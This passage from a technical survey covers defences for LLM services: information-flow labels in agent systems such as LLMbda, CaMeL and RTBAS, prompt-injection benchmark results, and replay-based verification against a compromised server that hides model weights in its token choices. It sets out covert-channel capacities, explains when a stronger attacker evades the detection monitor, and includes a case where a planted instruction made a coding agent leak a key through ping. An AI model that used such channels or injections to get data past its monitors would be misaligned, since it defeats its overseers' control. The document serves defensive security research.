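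This is not robust declassification, because LLMbda has no operation for declassifying anything and so no release for integrity to restrict. If an assistant has to give a restaurant the user's phone number, the number's label must already name the restaurant as a permitted reader. Garby and colleagues remark that swapping the roles of the two labels would turn `endorse` into a declassification operation. The theorem with the roles swapped would guarantee that declassifying a value doesn't make untrusted data trusted, but it would not stop an attacker from influencing what the program declassifies. To prevent that, a designer would have to require a trusted label before each release, as the FIDES integrity rule does, and prove a separate theorem.

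Garby and colleagues discuss a kind of robustness for endorsement. They give a version of `endorse` that marks each value it endorses and cannot endorse a marked value again, which prevents an attacker from using one endorsement to bring about another. They do not formally define what this achieves, and they explain why a definition is hard to find. Suppose a program endorses a value encrypted with a random key. An observer learns nothing at first, but a later release of the key makes the encrypted value informative. A definition based only on what an observer learns at each endorsement would therefore be wrong. Askarov and Myers's 2011 conditions are also based on knowledge, so extending them to a model that samples at random would need care.

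### Leaks at the edges of CaMeL

In CaMeL, an earlier agent system, a model turns the user's request into a program before anything reads untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks labels. Garby and colleagues report two gaps in that tracking.

The first involves steps that the program skips. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it because of a secret. If the secret instead leads the program to skip the change, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. LLMbda handles the equivalent case for conversations by stopping any program that tries to alter a public conversation because of a secret. Stopping reveals up to one bit, which the theorem allows for.

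The other gap is in the loop that retries failed programs. When a program breaks a rule, CaMeL stops it and tries again, and whether it stopped can depend on a secret. One stop reveals at most one bit, but the retry loop is ordinary code that CaMeL doesn't track. An attacker who can influence the attempts could collect a different bit each time until they had the whole secret. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the risk, but this gives no formal guarantee.

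In both cases, information escaped through something that reacted to the secret without carrying a label. Tracking must therefore cover code that doesn't run as well as code that does. It must also cover everything that can detect a failure and act on it, which in a commercial service might include retry loops, error reports and billing records. If the operator can't track such a component, the gateway should at least send it the same signal whatever the secret is.

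### The banking tests

To test LLMbda, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori. It first tries its plan on made-up data, so it can correct mistakes without reading anything a stranger wrote. It then writes a final plan, which may include endorsements, and runs it on the real data.

The Randori evaluation used the banking part of AgentDojo, with 16 tasks and nine attacks on each. The researchers ran every combination three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. The table compares Randori with their own runs of CaMeL, some of which did not finish.

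| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 in 432 |
| Randori, rules on | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 in 432 |
| Randori, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 in 432 |
| CaMeL, rules off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 in 240 |
| CaMeL, rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 in 382 |
| CaMeL, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 in 231 |
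| CaMeL, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 in 357 |

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's plan endorsed the file's contents. No secret leaked, so the attacks don't contradict the insulated theorem, which does not protect against a badly chosen endorsement.

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without rules and about twice as many as CaMeL with rules. But there were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. Part of the advantage comes from Randori being more permissive. When the researchers removed endorsement, its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo.

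The attack results are weak evidence that the labels work, because CaMeL stopped nearly every attack even with its rules turned off. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never involve, so writing the plan before reading untrusted text was normally enough to defeat it. The proofs are much better evidence than the benchmark that LLMbda protects secrets.

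### Narrow releases and looser labels

An agent can also use untrusted text safely if trusted code passes on only the value the agent needs. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads the log of a failed build, which an attacker may have influenced. The model proposes a file path from the log. Trusted code checks the path against the repository and issues a typed release, a value that can fill only the `file_path` field of one action. The log can't be used to select the tool or mark the change as approved.

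Santos-Grueiro calls this step declassification, but in this report's terms it is endorsement, because it makes untrusted text usable in a trusted field. The system does not track secrets. It requires one permission for the exact effect of an action and another for the action to happen at all. Otherwise, an attacker who couldn't change a payment might still cause the agent to make it twice.

In 400 coding runs, the system carried out no unauthorised action and completed 231 tasks. Of the rest, 73 failed because the gateway couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed effect was unauthorised, and 35 because the authorised action didn't solve the task. In a separate stress test, models proposed unauthorised values in 407 of 522 cases, and none took effect. Preventing unauthorised effects therefore depended heavily on the trusted checks. Somebody has to write a check for every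 field that matters, and a check that accepts too much would still let an attacker pick a harmful value.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) loosens the labels themselves. Before each step, a screening model picks the parts of the conversation that seem relevant. The system combines the labels of only those parts, then hides from the main model any part whose label is more restrictive than the combined one. If the combined label breaks a tool's rules, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the call. On AgentDojo, it stopped all the targeted attacks and completed only about 2% fewer tasks under attack.

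The screener can leak a secret through its choice of which public parts to show the main model. It reads the whole conversation, so a secret in the hidden text can affect that choice, and the main model's output may depend on which parts it receives. The output would then be labeled public although it depended on a secret. Zhong and colleagues overlook this when they argue that the screener's mistakes can't compromise security because the main model never sees the hidden text. To close this gap, the system would have to choose the parts without reading anything labeled more restrictively than the output.

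Asking the user also makes the user responsible for the release, so the terms of the approval matter. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), an approval to release sensitive data covers one message, recipient and set of sources, and it works only once. Approval doesn't endorse the data, which must still meet any minimum level of integrity that the operation requires. If that minimum is set to "trusted", the rule comes close to robust declassification, because a person's approval can't authorise the release of data that an attacker influenced.

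### Why labels cannot protect the weights

None of these systems keeps the weights secret. Costa and colleagues treat the model as public. Garby and colleagues compare runs with different data but the same model, so their theorem does not limit what the answers reveal about the model.

If a provider added the weights to the list of inputs and labelled them secret, every output would be secret too, and the gateway would have to refuse every answer. Hiding the weights in a variable wouldn't help, because the model can't compute anything without them. The provider could declassify each answer, but the answer also depends on the user's prompt. A robust release would therefore require endorsing the prompt first, and the earlier condition for endorsed prompts would apply. Labelling the training data secret would cause the same problem, because the training data affects every answer through the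 weights.

Labels therefore protect context data only, because the gateway can choose which texts the model reads for each request.

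## Checking that the server returned only the model's answer

Labels and endorsement restrict what a correctly working server may release, but they don't stop a server attacker from hiding pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. To catch that, the gateway also has to check that each answer is the one the model gives.

### Robustness against the server's own software

Under the condition for endorsed prompts, an answer may depend only on the weights, the endorsed fields and trusted random numbers. To hold a server attacker to this, the gateway picks a random seed r and records it before the server starts work. It then releases an answer y to the prompt p, with settings s, only if

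y = F(W, p, s, r),

where W is the weights and F is the ordinary loop of computing scores and drawing tokens. The attacker's software can compute anything it likes, but it doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Any two attacks that get an answer released therefore get the same answer released, as robust declassification requires. The API failed that condition when the attacks were prompts, because F depends on the prompt. It can meet the condition when the attacks are server programs, because F doesn't depend on them.

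Inference verification enforces this rule by recomputing answers on a trusted machine and comparing them with what the server returned. The gateway only has to repeat the computation, whereas a filter has to judge whether an answer is harmful. The check therefore requires no understanding of the model and works equally well for a model that nobody has verified.

The attacker can still return nothing, or something that fails the check. If the gateway then sent the user an error message, the attacker could communicate one bit per request by choosing whether to fail. The gateway can instead have the trusted machine produce the answer, as Rinberg and colleagues suggest. The user then gets the same text whether or not the attacker fails the check, though the delay may differ.

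The check depends on how the seed is chosen as well as on the comparison. A server that could try several seeds and choose which answer to return could leak information through that choice.

### How a replay works

Many servers draw tokens by the Gumbel-Max method instead of laying probabilities end to end. The server derives a random number gᵢ for every token i from the seed and the position in the text, then picks the token with the largest total

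scoreᵢ + T · gᵢ,

where T is the temperature. Suppose T is 1 and three tokens have scores of 5.0, 4.2 and 3.0. If the seed gives them random numbers of 0.1, 1.3 and 0.4, the totals are 5.1, 5.5 and 3.4, so the server must return the second token. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can work this out.

The trusted machine reads the prompt and the finished answer in one pass, which gives the scores at every position, and checks each token given the text the server returned before it. If it generated the answer again instead, a single different word would soon lead to a quite different continuation. Rinberg and colleagues report that the checking pass has 3 to 10 times the throughput of ordinary generation, so the trusted machine can be smaller than the servers it checks.

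Weaker checks leave the attacker much more freedom. A test of whether the text is *plausible* accepts every fluent answer the model might have given. Other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal numbers, but *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) points out that a dishonest server can write any text it likes, run the real model on that text and report perfect fingerprints. Fixing the seed removes nearly all of this freedom. In the paper's tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and those that differed usually had only two or three candidates.

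Karvonen and colleagues designed their method mainly for customers and providers who want to catch mistakes, such as a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen. Their method detected a model stored at 4-bit precision instead of 16-bit almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It had more trouble detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest servers used several types of hardware. When the checking machine had the same hardware and software as the server, the method detected the temperature change from a few thousand tokens.

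The check is more precise when it runs the same software as the server, but whoever compromised the server's software may also have compromised the copy used for the check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using a version of the code from before the break-in, or a separate system that a different team runs.

### Why honest answers sometimes fail to match

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A busy server groups requests, and the size of the group can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The effect is tiny, but it can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. If their totals are 5.50 and 5.49, a rounding difference of 0.02 is enough.

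Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and merged the answers into a tree that branches wherever they diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%.

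The gateway must tolerate these differences or it will reject legitimate answers. But if it accepts any of m tokens at a position, a server attacker can leak up to log₂ m bits by choosing among them, which is one bit when it accepts two tokens.

A provider could remove the tolerance by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, however busy the server is. On fixed hardware, the gateway could then require an exact match. Exact matches across different machines take more computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a library for this purpose that slowed inference on a single GPU by 58–98%. Rinberg and colleagues propose a less computationally demanding improvement, in which an honest server settles near-ties by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order.

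### A game for smuggling out weights

Rinberg and colleagues describe the attack as a game:

1. A referee draws a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and a seed.
2. The attacker on the server sees both and writes an answer.
3. The checker examines the answer and the seed. If it flags the answer, the attacker loses.
4. An accomplice outside reads the answer and must state the whole string.

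The first of three theorems proves that the accomplice succeeds with probability at most N/2ⁿ, whatever method it and the attacker agree on in advance. This is the earlier counting bound, except that N is the number of different answers the checker *accepts* instead of the number of all possible answers. For example, a 500-token answer can carry at most 10 bits if the checker accepts either of two tokens at ten positions and only one token at every other position.

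The theorem also gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, but the bound is useless in practice. It falls below 100% only when the threshold is so loose that the attacker could send arbitrary tokens, so the provider has to measure the rate instead.

The other two theorems assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed. Suppose that a fraction p of positions have q acceptable tokens and the rest have one. If the attacker has limited time to search for convenient answers, the answer carries at most slightly more than p · log₂ q bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate from their experiments that p = 0.02 and q = 2, which gives about 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in 500 tokens.

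The strictest design reveals the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token. Rinberg and colleagues describe the resulting bound as the stronger of the two, but their printed formula gives a far weaker bound of 0.86 bits per token for the same p and q. The formula appears to contain a mistake. If we calculate the capacity directly from their description, in which the attacker controls 2% of the tokens and the rest look random to the accomplice, we get about 0.0003 bits per token.

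All three results depend on several assumptions:

- The checking machine runs its code faithfully and offers the attacker no exit of its own.
- The system logs every prompt, answer and seed correctly, and nobody can alter the logs.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the machine will check.
- The attacker can't choose or influence the seeds.
- Nothing leaks by other routes, such as the timing of replies.

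The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its main text allows outside attackers to set them, but an appendix rules this out and recommends that users have no control over them. Following the appendix protects weights better. However, Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers set seeds so they can check open models. A provider can't fully protect weights and fully support these checks with one seed.

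If the gateway checks only a sample of answers, it catches persistent attackers much more easily than occasional ones. When 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But an attacker who needs only one answer has a 99% chance of escaping a 1% sample. Checking an answer after it is sent can detect a leak but not prevent it, so the release condition holds only if the gateway checks every answer before sending it.

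### What the 2025 experiments measured

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. At each position in an answer, they counted the tokens their check would accept and assumed the attacker could exploit all of them. This assumption covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as the attacker uses only tokens the check accepts.

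The check sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if, given the seed, rounding could plausibly explain it. Any other token is suspicious if it is among the model's top few choices before the random numbers are added, and dangerous if it isn't. If the cutoff is the top eight, a suspicious token counts as 3 bits. A dangerous token counts as a free choice from the whole vocabulary, which is about 16 bits.

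On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an undetected attacker could send about 0.08 bits per token, less than 0.5% of the information that unrestricted tokens could carry. If the server sends about a terabyte of traffic a day, sending out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The 200-fold figure is less impressive for two reasons. The baseline is a server that lets the attacker send arbitrary tokens, which a simple filter for gibberish would already stop. The attacker also may not need every bit of the weights, as the title of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests. If the attacker could shrink the weights tenfold and still have a useful model, stealing them would take 20 days instead of 200.

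The false-alarm rate is also unclear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1% of honest tokens, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times smaller. For 500-token answers, that is the difference between up to five false alarms per answer and one in every 20 answers. The smaller figure is more likely to be correct, because the paper plots the rate in percent and a later experiment is consistent with that figure. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* applied the same three classes to honest answers from Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers repeatedly drew 250 answers at random from a pool of 250, allowing repeats, and 98.4% of these samples contained a dangerous token. We would expect almost exactly that percentage if four answers in the pool each contained one dangerous token. Four tokens out of about 52,000 is a rate of roughly 0.01%.

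Even this rate is too high for a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token, because a busy server would trigger it constantly.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

The 2026 work addresses this problem with a test that accumulates evidence and can run indefinitely. It treats monitoring as a series of bets against the server's honesty. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

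1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious kind of mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and one without it halves the score. If honest answers contain the mismatch 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the expected score doesn't grow. If half of the answers contain it, the score grows at an average compound rate of about 66% per answer and reaches 200 after about 11 answers.

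The researchers set the alarm at a score of 200. A score that can't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of reaching that level, however long the monitor runs. They allowed another 0.5% for the chance that q is too low, so the total probability of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime is at most 1%.

Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so counting every mismatch would not work. The test instead uses the gap between the two highest totals. Where the gap was smallest, 10–40% of honest tokens failed to match, compared with fewer than 0.1% where it was widest. The monitor runs seven bets with different minimum gaps and averages their scores. For each model, the researchers used 125 honest answers to choose the gaps and another 125 to estimate the values of q.

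They then tested two attackers. The weaker one doesn't know the seed, so it often makes changes in places where rounding doesn't explain them well. The stronger one knows the seed and can keep its changes close to what rounding would produce. The table shows how the monitor performed on 1,000 randomly drawn series of 250 answers for each setting. The last two columns give the stronger attacker's highest tested rate.

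| Model | Honest answers with a mismatch | Weaker attacker: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attacker: hidden bits per token | Stronger attacker: series caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87.2% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.8% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every series and never raised an alarm on honest answers. The older three-class rule, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, missed the weaker attacker every time and raised an alarm on every matching honest series.

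How often the monitor caught the stronger attacker depended on the model and the rate. At half the rate in the table, it still caught every Qwen3-32B series, but only 46% of the Llama series. At the lowest rate tested, around 0.01 bits per token, it caught almost none on any model. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Their honest answers had more mismatches at wide gaps, which made the attacker's changes harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

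All the series for a given setting came from one pool of 250 answers, so the percentages don't show how much the results would vary on new prompts. The stronger attacker might also have been caught after more than 250 answers.

### An accomplice who chooses the prompts

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble those used for calibration, but an accomplice with an ordinary API account can send different ones. The researchers say the assumption can fail when the mix of prompts shifts or when users choose prompts in response to earlier answers.

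Letting users choose the prompts could harm the provider in two ways. Unusual prompts might make honest answers mismatch more often, causing false alarms that lead the operator to loosen the test. Some prompts might also produce more near-ties between tokens, which would give an attacker on the server more choices per answer. Rinberg and colleagues' theorems cover any prompt, but their estimate that 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens comes from ordinary conversations. They don't establish how large that figure could become when an attacker picks the prompts.

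A provider can rely less on averages by measuring every answer, whoever wrote the prompt. The checking machine already computes which tokens it would accept at each position, so it can add up the corresponding bits for each answer. The gateway could then limit the total for each account and for the whole service.

In the 2026 experiments, the accomplice also needed the API to return log-probabilities. Leaving them out blocks the decoding method the researchers tested, but the researchers warn that an attacker could use a slower method that needs only the text.

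### Leaks that pass the check

Like the condition for endorsed prompts, this one does not limit what F itself reveals, so Rinberg and colleagues had to exclude models that reveal their weights as intended behaviour. If someone had trained the model to recite its parameters when given a certain phrase, the trusted machine would produce the same text and approve the server's output.

Every attack that works through prompts alone also passes inference verification, including distillation, which Rinberg and colleagues say needs an entirely different set of defences. With verification in place, an attacker on the server who has an accomplice can do roughly what an attacker using only prompts can do, plus whatever the tolerance for rounding lets through.

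That remainder would leak weights only slowly. At 0.03 bits per token, the rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a server sending a terabyte of text a day would need nearly three years to leak a terabyte of weights, assuming four bytes of text per token. But the same attack could leak short secrets quickly. Over 250 answers, it would carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. Detection may also come too late. On Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, the median alarm came after 85 answers, by which time nearly 1,000 bits would have leaked.

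An attacker on the server can read passwords and private documents in the context, so this check gives this data little protection. Leaking a short secret can even expose the weights. Rinberg and colleagues note that someone who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key.

Their experiments also leave out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely proposal, which would give an attacker on the server more choice of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested speculative decoding either. A provider that uses it would also need to replay the small model's proposals.

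### Proofs instead of a second computation

A replay requires a second machine that holds the weights. Cryptographic proofs of inference would remove this requirement, because anyone can check them without having the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without listing them, and the server attaches a proof that its answer came from those weights.

These proofs have become much faster to produce, but they still take far longer than a replay. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a complete 4,096-token sequence from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens.

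Sable comes closest to the condition for a server attacker. It covers every token, the point where the answer stops, and the random draws from a fixed seed. It also replaces ordinary arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so there are no rounding differences to tolerate. But the provider must serve this whole-number model, whose top choice agrees with the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. A provider could avoid this by checking the proofs inside the gateway and never sending them out.

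Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. *Maverick* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check the random draws, so a server attacker could still choose among plausible tokens.

Other systems save time by proving only part of the computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. The five always include the first and last pieces, so the chance of catching a single false piece elsewhere is 3 in 161. Song's system works with the ordinary arithmetic of commercial servers, but its default settings allow just under half of the tokens to violate the sampling rule. This check may be enough to catch a provider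 that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it leaves far too much room for hidden data.

Song also shows that a missing proof can leak information. If the proof system works with whole numbers and the server doesn't, an honest server sometimes can't prove its answer, depending on the model's hidden internal values. A gateway that relies on such proofs must therefore treat a failed proof as carefully as a failed replay.

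## Writing the full condition and testing it

A provider needs several of these conditions at once, because each leaves a gap that another can fill. Suppose a company sells text answers from a model with 100 billion 8-bit parameters and sends 40 million answers a month. All the figures in its specification are invented.

| Clause | Requirement | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | The weights W. Users may learn only what the ordinary sampling loop F reveals in answer to their prompts | The provider can accept customers learning how the model behaves |
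| Attackers | Anyone may open accounts and choose prompts. An accomplice may control the software on the model servers | No attacker controls the gateway, the checking machine or the source of seeds |
| Endorsed fields | Prompt, temperature (0 or 1) and maximum length (up to 500 tokens). The gateway rejects any other field and draws the seed itself | These fields are safe to leave to the user |
| Check | A fixed classifier reads only the endorsed fields. Every rejected prompt gets the same message | The classifier catches enough extraction prompts to be worth running |
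| Leakage bound | At most 10,000 answers per customer per month | The provider can tell which accounts belong to one customer |
| Replay | A trusted machine recomputes every answer before it leaves. If more than ten positions have two acceptable tokens, or any token fails, the gateway sends the trusted machine's own answer | The trusted machine runs its code faithfully |
| Timing | Every reply leaves 60 seconds after the request arrives | The trusted machine always finishes in time |

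With e for the endorsed fields and r for the seed, as before, the whole condition is

reply = F(W, e, r) if the check accepts e, and the fixed message if it doesn't.

The one allowance is that a server attacker may choose between two tokens at up to ten positions.

At the earlier limit of about 8,300 bits per answer, one customer can learn at most 83 million bits a month, about a ten-thousandth of the 800 billion bits in the weights. But the month's 40 million answers can together carry 332 billion bits. If every customer cooperated, the bound would exceed the size of the weights in the third month, so the bound is useful only if the provider can recognise a copier's many accounts.

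The specification limits a server attacker much more tightly. Ten two-way choices carry about 10 bits per answer, which adds up to 400 million bits a month over the whole service. At that rate, leaking all the weights would take more than 160 years, though leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 26 answers.

### Four requests

In one example of a request that complies, a customer asks why most coasts have two high tides a day and sets the temperature to 1 and the maximum length to 300 tokens. The gateway accepts the prompt and draws a seed, and the server returns 180 tokens. In the replay, two positions have near-tied tokens, and the gateway sends the answer after 60 seconds.

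Three variations each break a different clause:

- The request includes a seed, and the gateway uses it. This breaks the endorsed-fields clause, because the user now controls the random draw.
- The classifier is overloaded and returns no verdict, so the gateway accepts the prompt by default. This breaks the check clause, because other people's traffic helped decide whether the model answered.
- The replay finds 14 near-ties, and the gateway sends the server's answer anyway. This breaks the replay clause, because a server attacker could have hidden 14 bits in the wording.

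The user might receive the same paragraph about tides in all four cases, so a reviewer has to examine the gateway or compare several runs to tell which requests complied.

### What a proof can cover

The gateway is a small program, so its developers can prove things about it even though nobody can verify the model. The proof can treat the model as an unspecified function, as Garby and colleagues did for agents. For example, it could show that for given weights, endorsed fields and seed, the user receives one of at most 1,025 texts, whatever the server does. (Ten two-way choices give 1,024 texts, and the trusted machine's own answer may add one.)

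| Clause | What a proof about the gateway can show | What the provider has to measure or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed fields | No other part of the request reaches the model | Whether the list permits too much |
| Check | The classifier reads nothing else, and rejected prompts never reach the model | How many extraction prompts it misses |
| Leakage bound | No customer record exceeds 10,000 answers | How often one person holds several records |
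| Replay | No answer leaves unchecked | Whether the trusted machine is sound, and how often honest answers have more than ten near-ties |
| Timing | The gateway releases every reply on schedule | Whether the network adds delays that depend on a secret |

Such a proof can't show that the answers are harmless, because it holds for every function that could replace the model, including one that does harm by answering each prompt with the next slice of its own weights. The proof can still show that the number of answers is limited, because that limit doesn't depend on what the answers contain.

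The proof must also cover every route by which data can leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code file that made the agent read a secret key and include it in the address to ping. The computer's routine lookup of that address would then send the key to the attacker. The paper also points out that enforcing a policy doesn't show that it is the right policy. For a gateway, the list of routes should include error messages and address lookups. The proof also depends on sound underlying software, for which a machine-checked operating-system kernel is a good platform.

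Before they write the gateway, designers can check for mistakes with Alloy, a tool that searches small models of a design for errors. Alloy ordinarily examines one run at a time, but *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) extends it to compare several. A model with two customers, two possible secrets and a handful of requests might be enough to expose a mistake such as a cache that the customers share by accident.

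### Security relative to a reference system

A proof can also compare a system with a safer version of itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) does this for agents that follow a fixed plan. The safer version, or reference agent, has the same plan and monitor, but its model never follows instructions hidden in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can use it to distinguish two secrets only when they could also distinguish them by sending some input to the reference agent.

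Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. It still meets the condition if a hidden instruction makes it send the calendar, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. But it violates the condition if the instruction makes it add a password reset code. Dongol proved or refuted the condition for 25 small agents in Isabelle/HOL, which checks proofs by computer. Each refutation gives an attack that a developer can run as a test.

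One of these agents shows why the specification needs a timing clause. The user approves the exact text of a reply, and the monitor lets the agent send that text once. A hidden instruction then tells the agent to send a secret. The monitor blocks the attempt unless the secret equals the approved reply, so the attacker receives the same message either way. But if the two are equal, the message arrives one step early, so an attacker who sees the timing learns that they match.

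This approach suits context data better than weights. Some prompt can distinguish almost any two sets of weights that behave differently, so a server that sent out its weights would reveal few distinctions that an ordinary API couldn't, given enough prompts. This comparison doesn't account for the number of prompts needed, which is most of the protection for weights. Dongol also leaves probabilistic and quantitative guarantees outside the framework.

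### Comparing four runs

A single run can violate a rule such as "no reply exceeds 500 tokens". Other conditions, called hyperproperties, restrict how several runs compare. Noninterference, for example, compares two runs with different secrets. Cecchetti and colleagues show that robustness is a *4-safety* hyperproperty, so four finite runs, one for each pairing of two secrets with two attacks, are enough to demonstrate a violation.

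Suppose the imagined gateway wrongly passes two unlisted fields to the model server and the checking machine. One is a reference number, which the software repeats in its reply. The other is a trace switch, which makes the software add a number computed from the weights to its reply. The prompt and seed stay the same throughout.

| Weights | Reference 7 | Reference 8 | Trace off | Trace on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
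| W₁ | Yes (7) | Yes (8) | Yes | Yes 31 |
| W₂ | Yes (7) | Yes (8) | Yes | Yes 58 |

Both fields change the reply in the first row, but a tester can't tell from that row alone whether either change reveals anything about the weights. The second row shows that the reference number never separates W₁ from W₂, whereas the two sets of weights look alike with the trace off and different with it on. A tester who compared them only with the trace off would have missed the leak.

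The endorsed fields must be the same in all four runs, since otherwise any two different prompts would count as a violation. If W₁ and W₂ already give different replies under both attacks, the condition holds for that pair and the test finds nothing, so two unrelated models would usually be a useless pair. The two sets of weights from the zebra example work better because they give identical answers until the word appears. If the tester sends a message about zebras from another customer's account and the first customer's replies then differ between W₁ and W₂, that message has leaked into the first customer's context.

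A less demanding test needs only one set of weights. The tester fixes the weights, endorsed fields and seed, then changes everything else an outsider can influence, such as other customers' traffic. The specification requires the model's answer to stay the same, except in the few near-ties. If the answer changes, the tester can use four runs to find out whether the change reveals anything about the weights.

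To test the gateway alone, a developer can replace the model on both the server and the checking machine with a short program that copies everything it receives into its reply. Any unlisted field that gets through will then show up in the reply at once, whereas a real model's reply might depend on that field for only one prompt in a million.

### Testing with planted secrets

An outside auditor usually can't change the weights, but they can plant secrets in data they control. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) tested 3,156 agent add-ons this way, using fake access keys. The researchers ran each add-on three times under ordinary conditions and three times with hostile input, and counted a leak if it appeared in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run. If hostile input triggers a leak one time in ten, three hostile runs have only a 27% chance of catching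 it.

Searching for an exact copy works for a random key, but a model can reveal other secrets without repeating them. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word and had them write stories. One model given "violin" avoided the word but described an elegant stringed instrument. When a guesser compared two stories, leakage rates reached 79%. To match the definition of robustness, the test should therefore check whether someone can tell which secret was present.

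A paired test can also show a leak that isn't there. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared 244 pairs of agent runs that differed only in a secret that neither run disclosed. A classifier given only the agents' behaviour could tell the two runs apart up to 56.6% of the time, more often than chance would explain. The researchers traced this signal to how they had built the test set. To avoid this, a tester should run the two versions in random order and repeat each one.

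Comparisons need many more runs when outputs are sampled randomly. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that the number of runs needed per condition grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the distance between the two sets of output probabilities. To detect a difference of one percentage point in how often a model says "yes", a tester needs on the order of 10,000 runs with each secret. If the gateway lets the tester fix the seed, one run per combination may be enough, though rounding differences could still affect the results.

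### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 independent comparisons with randomly drawn prompts and finds no violation. If each comparison had a probability q of exposing a violation, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.0003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. At the imagined company's volume, a rate just under that limit could still mean 12,000 violations a month.

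The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, not to a prompt that an attacker picks. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ sequences of four tokens. If a fault needs one particular sequence, 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it.

Testing a random sample of prompts can miss a leak even when the full set is small. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt produced the secret. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random would on average have found no leak in 41% of those cases. When only one prompt leaks, the auditor has a 94% chance of missing it.

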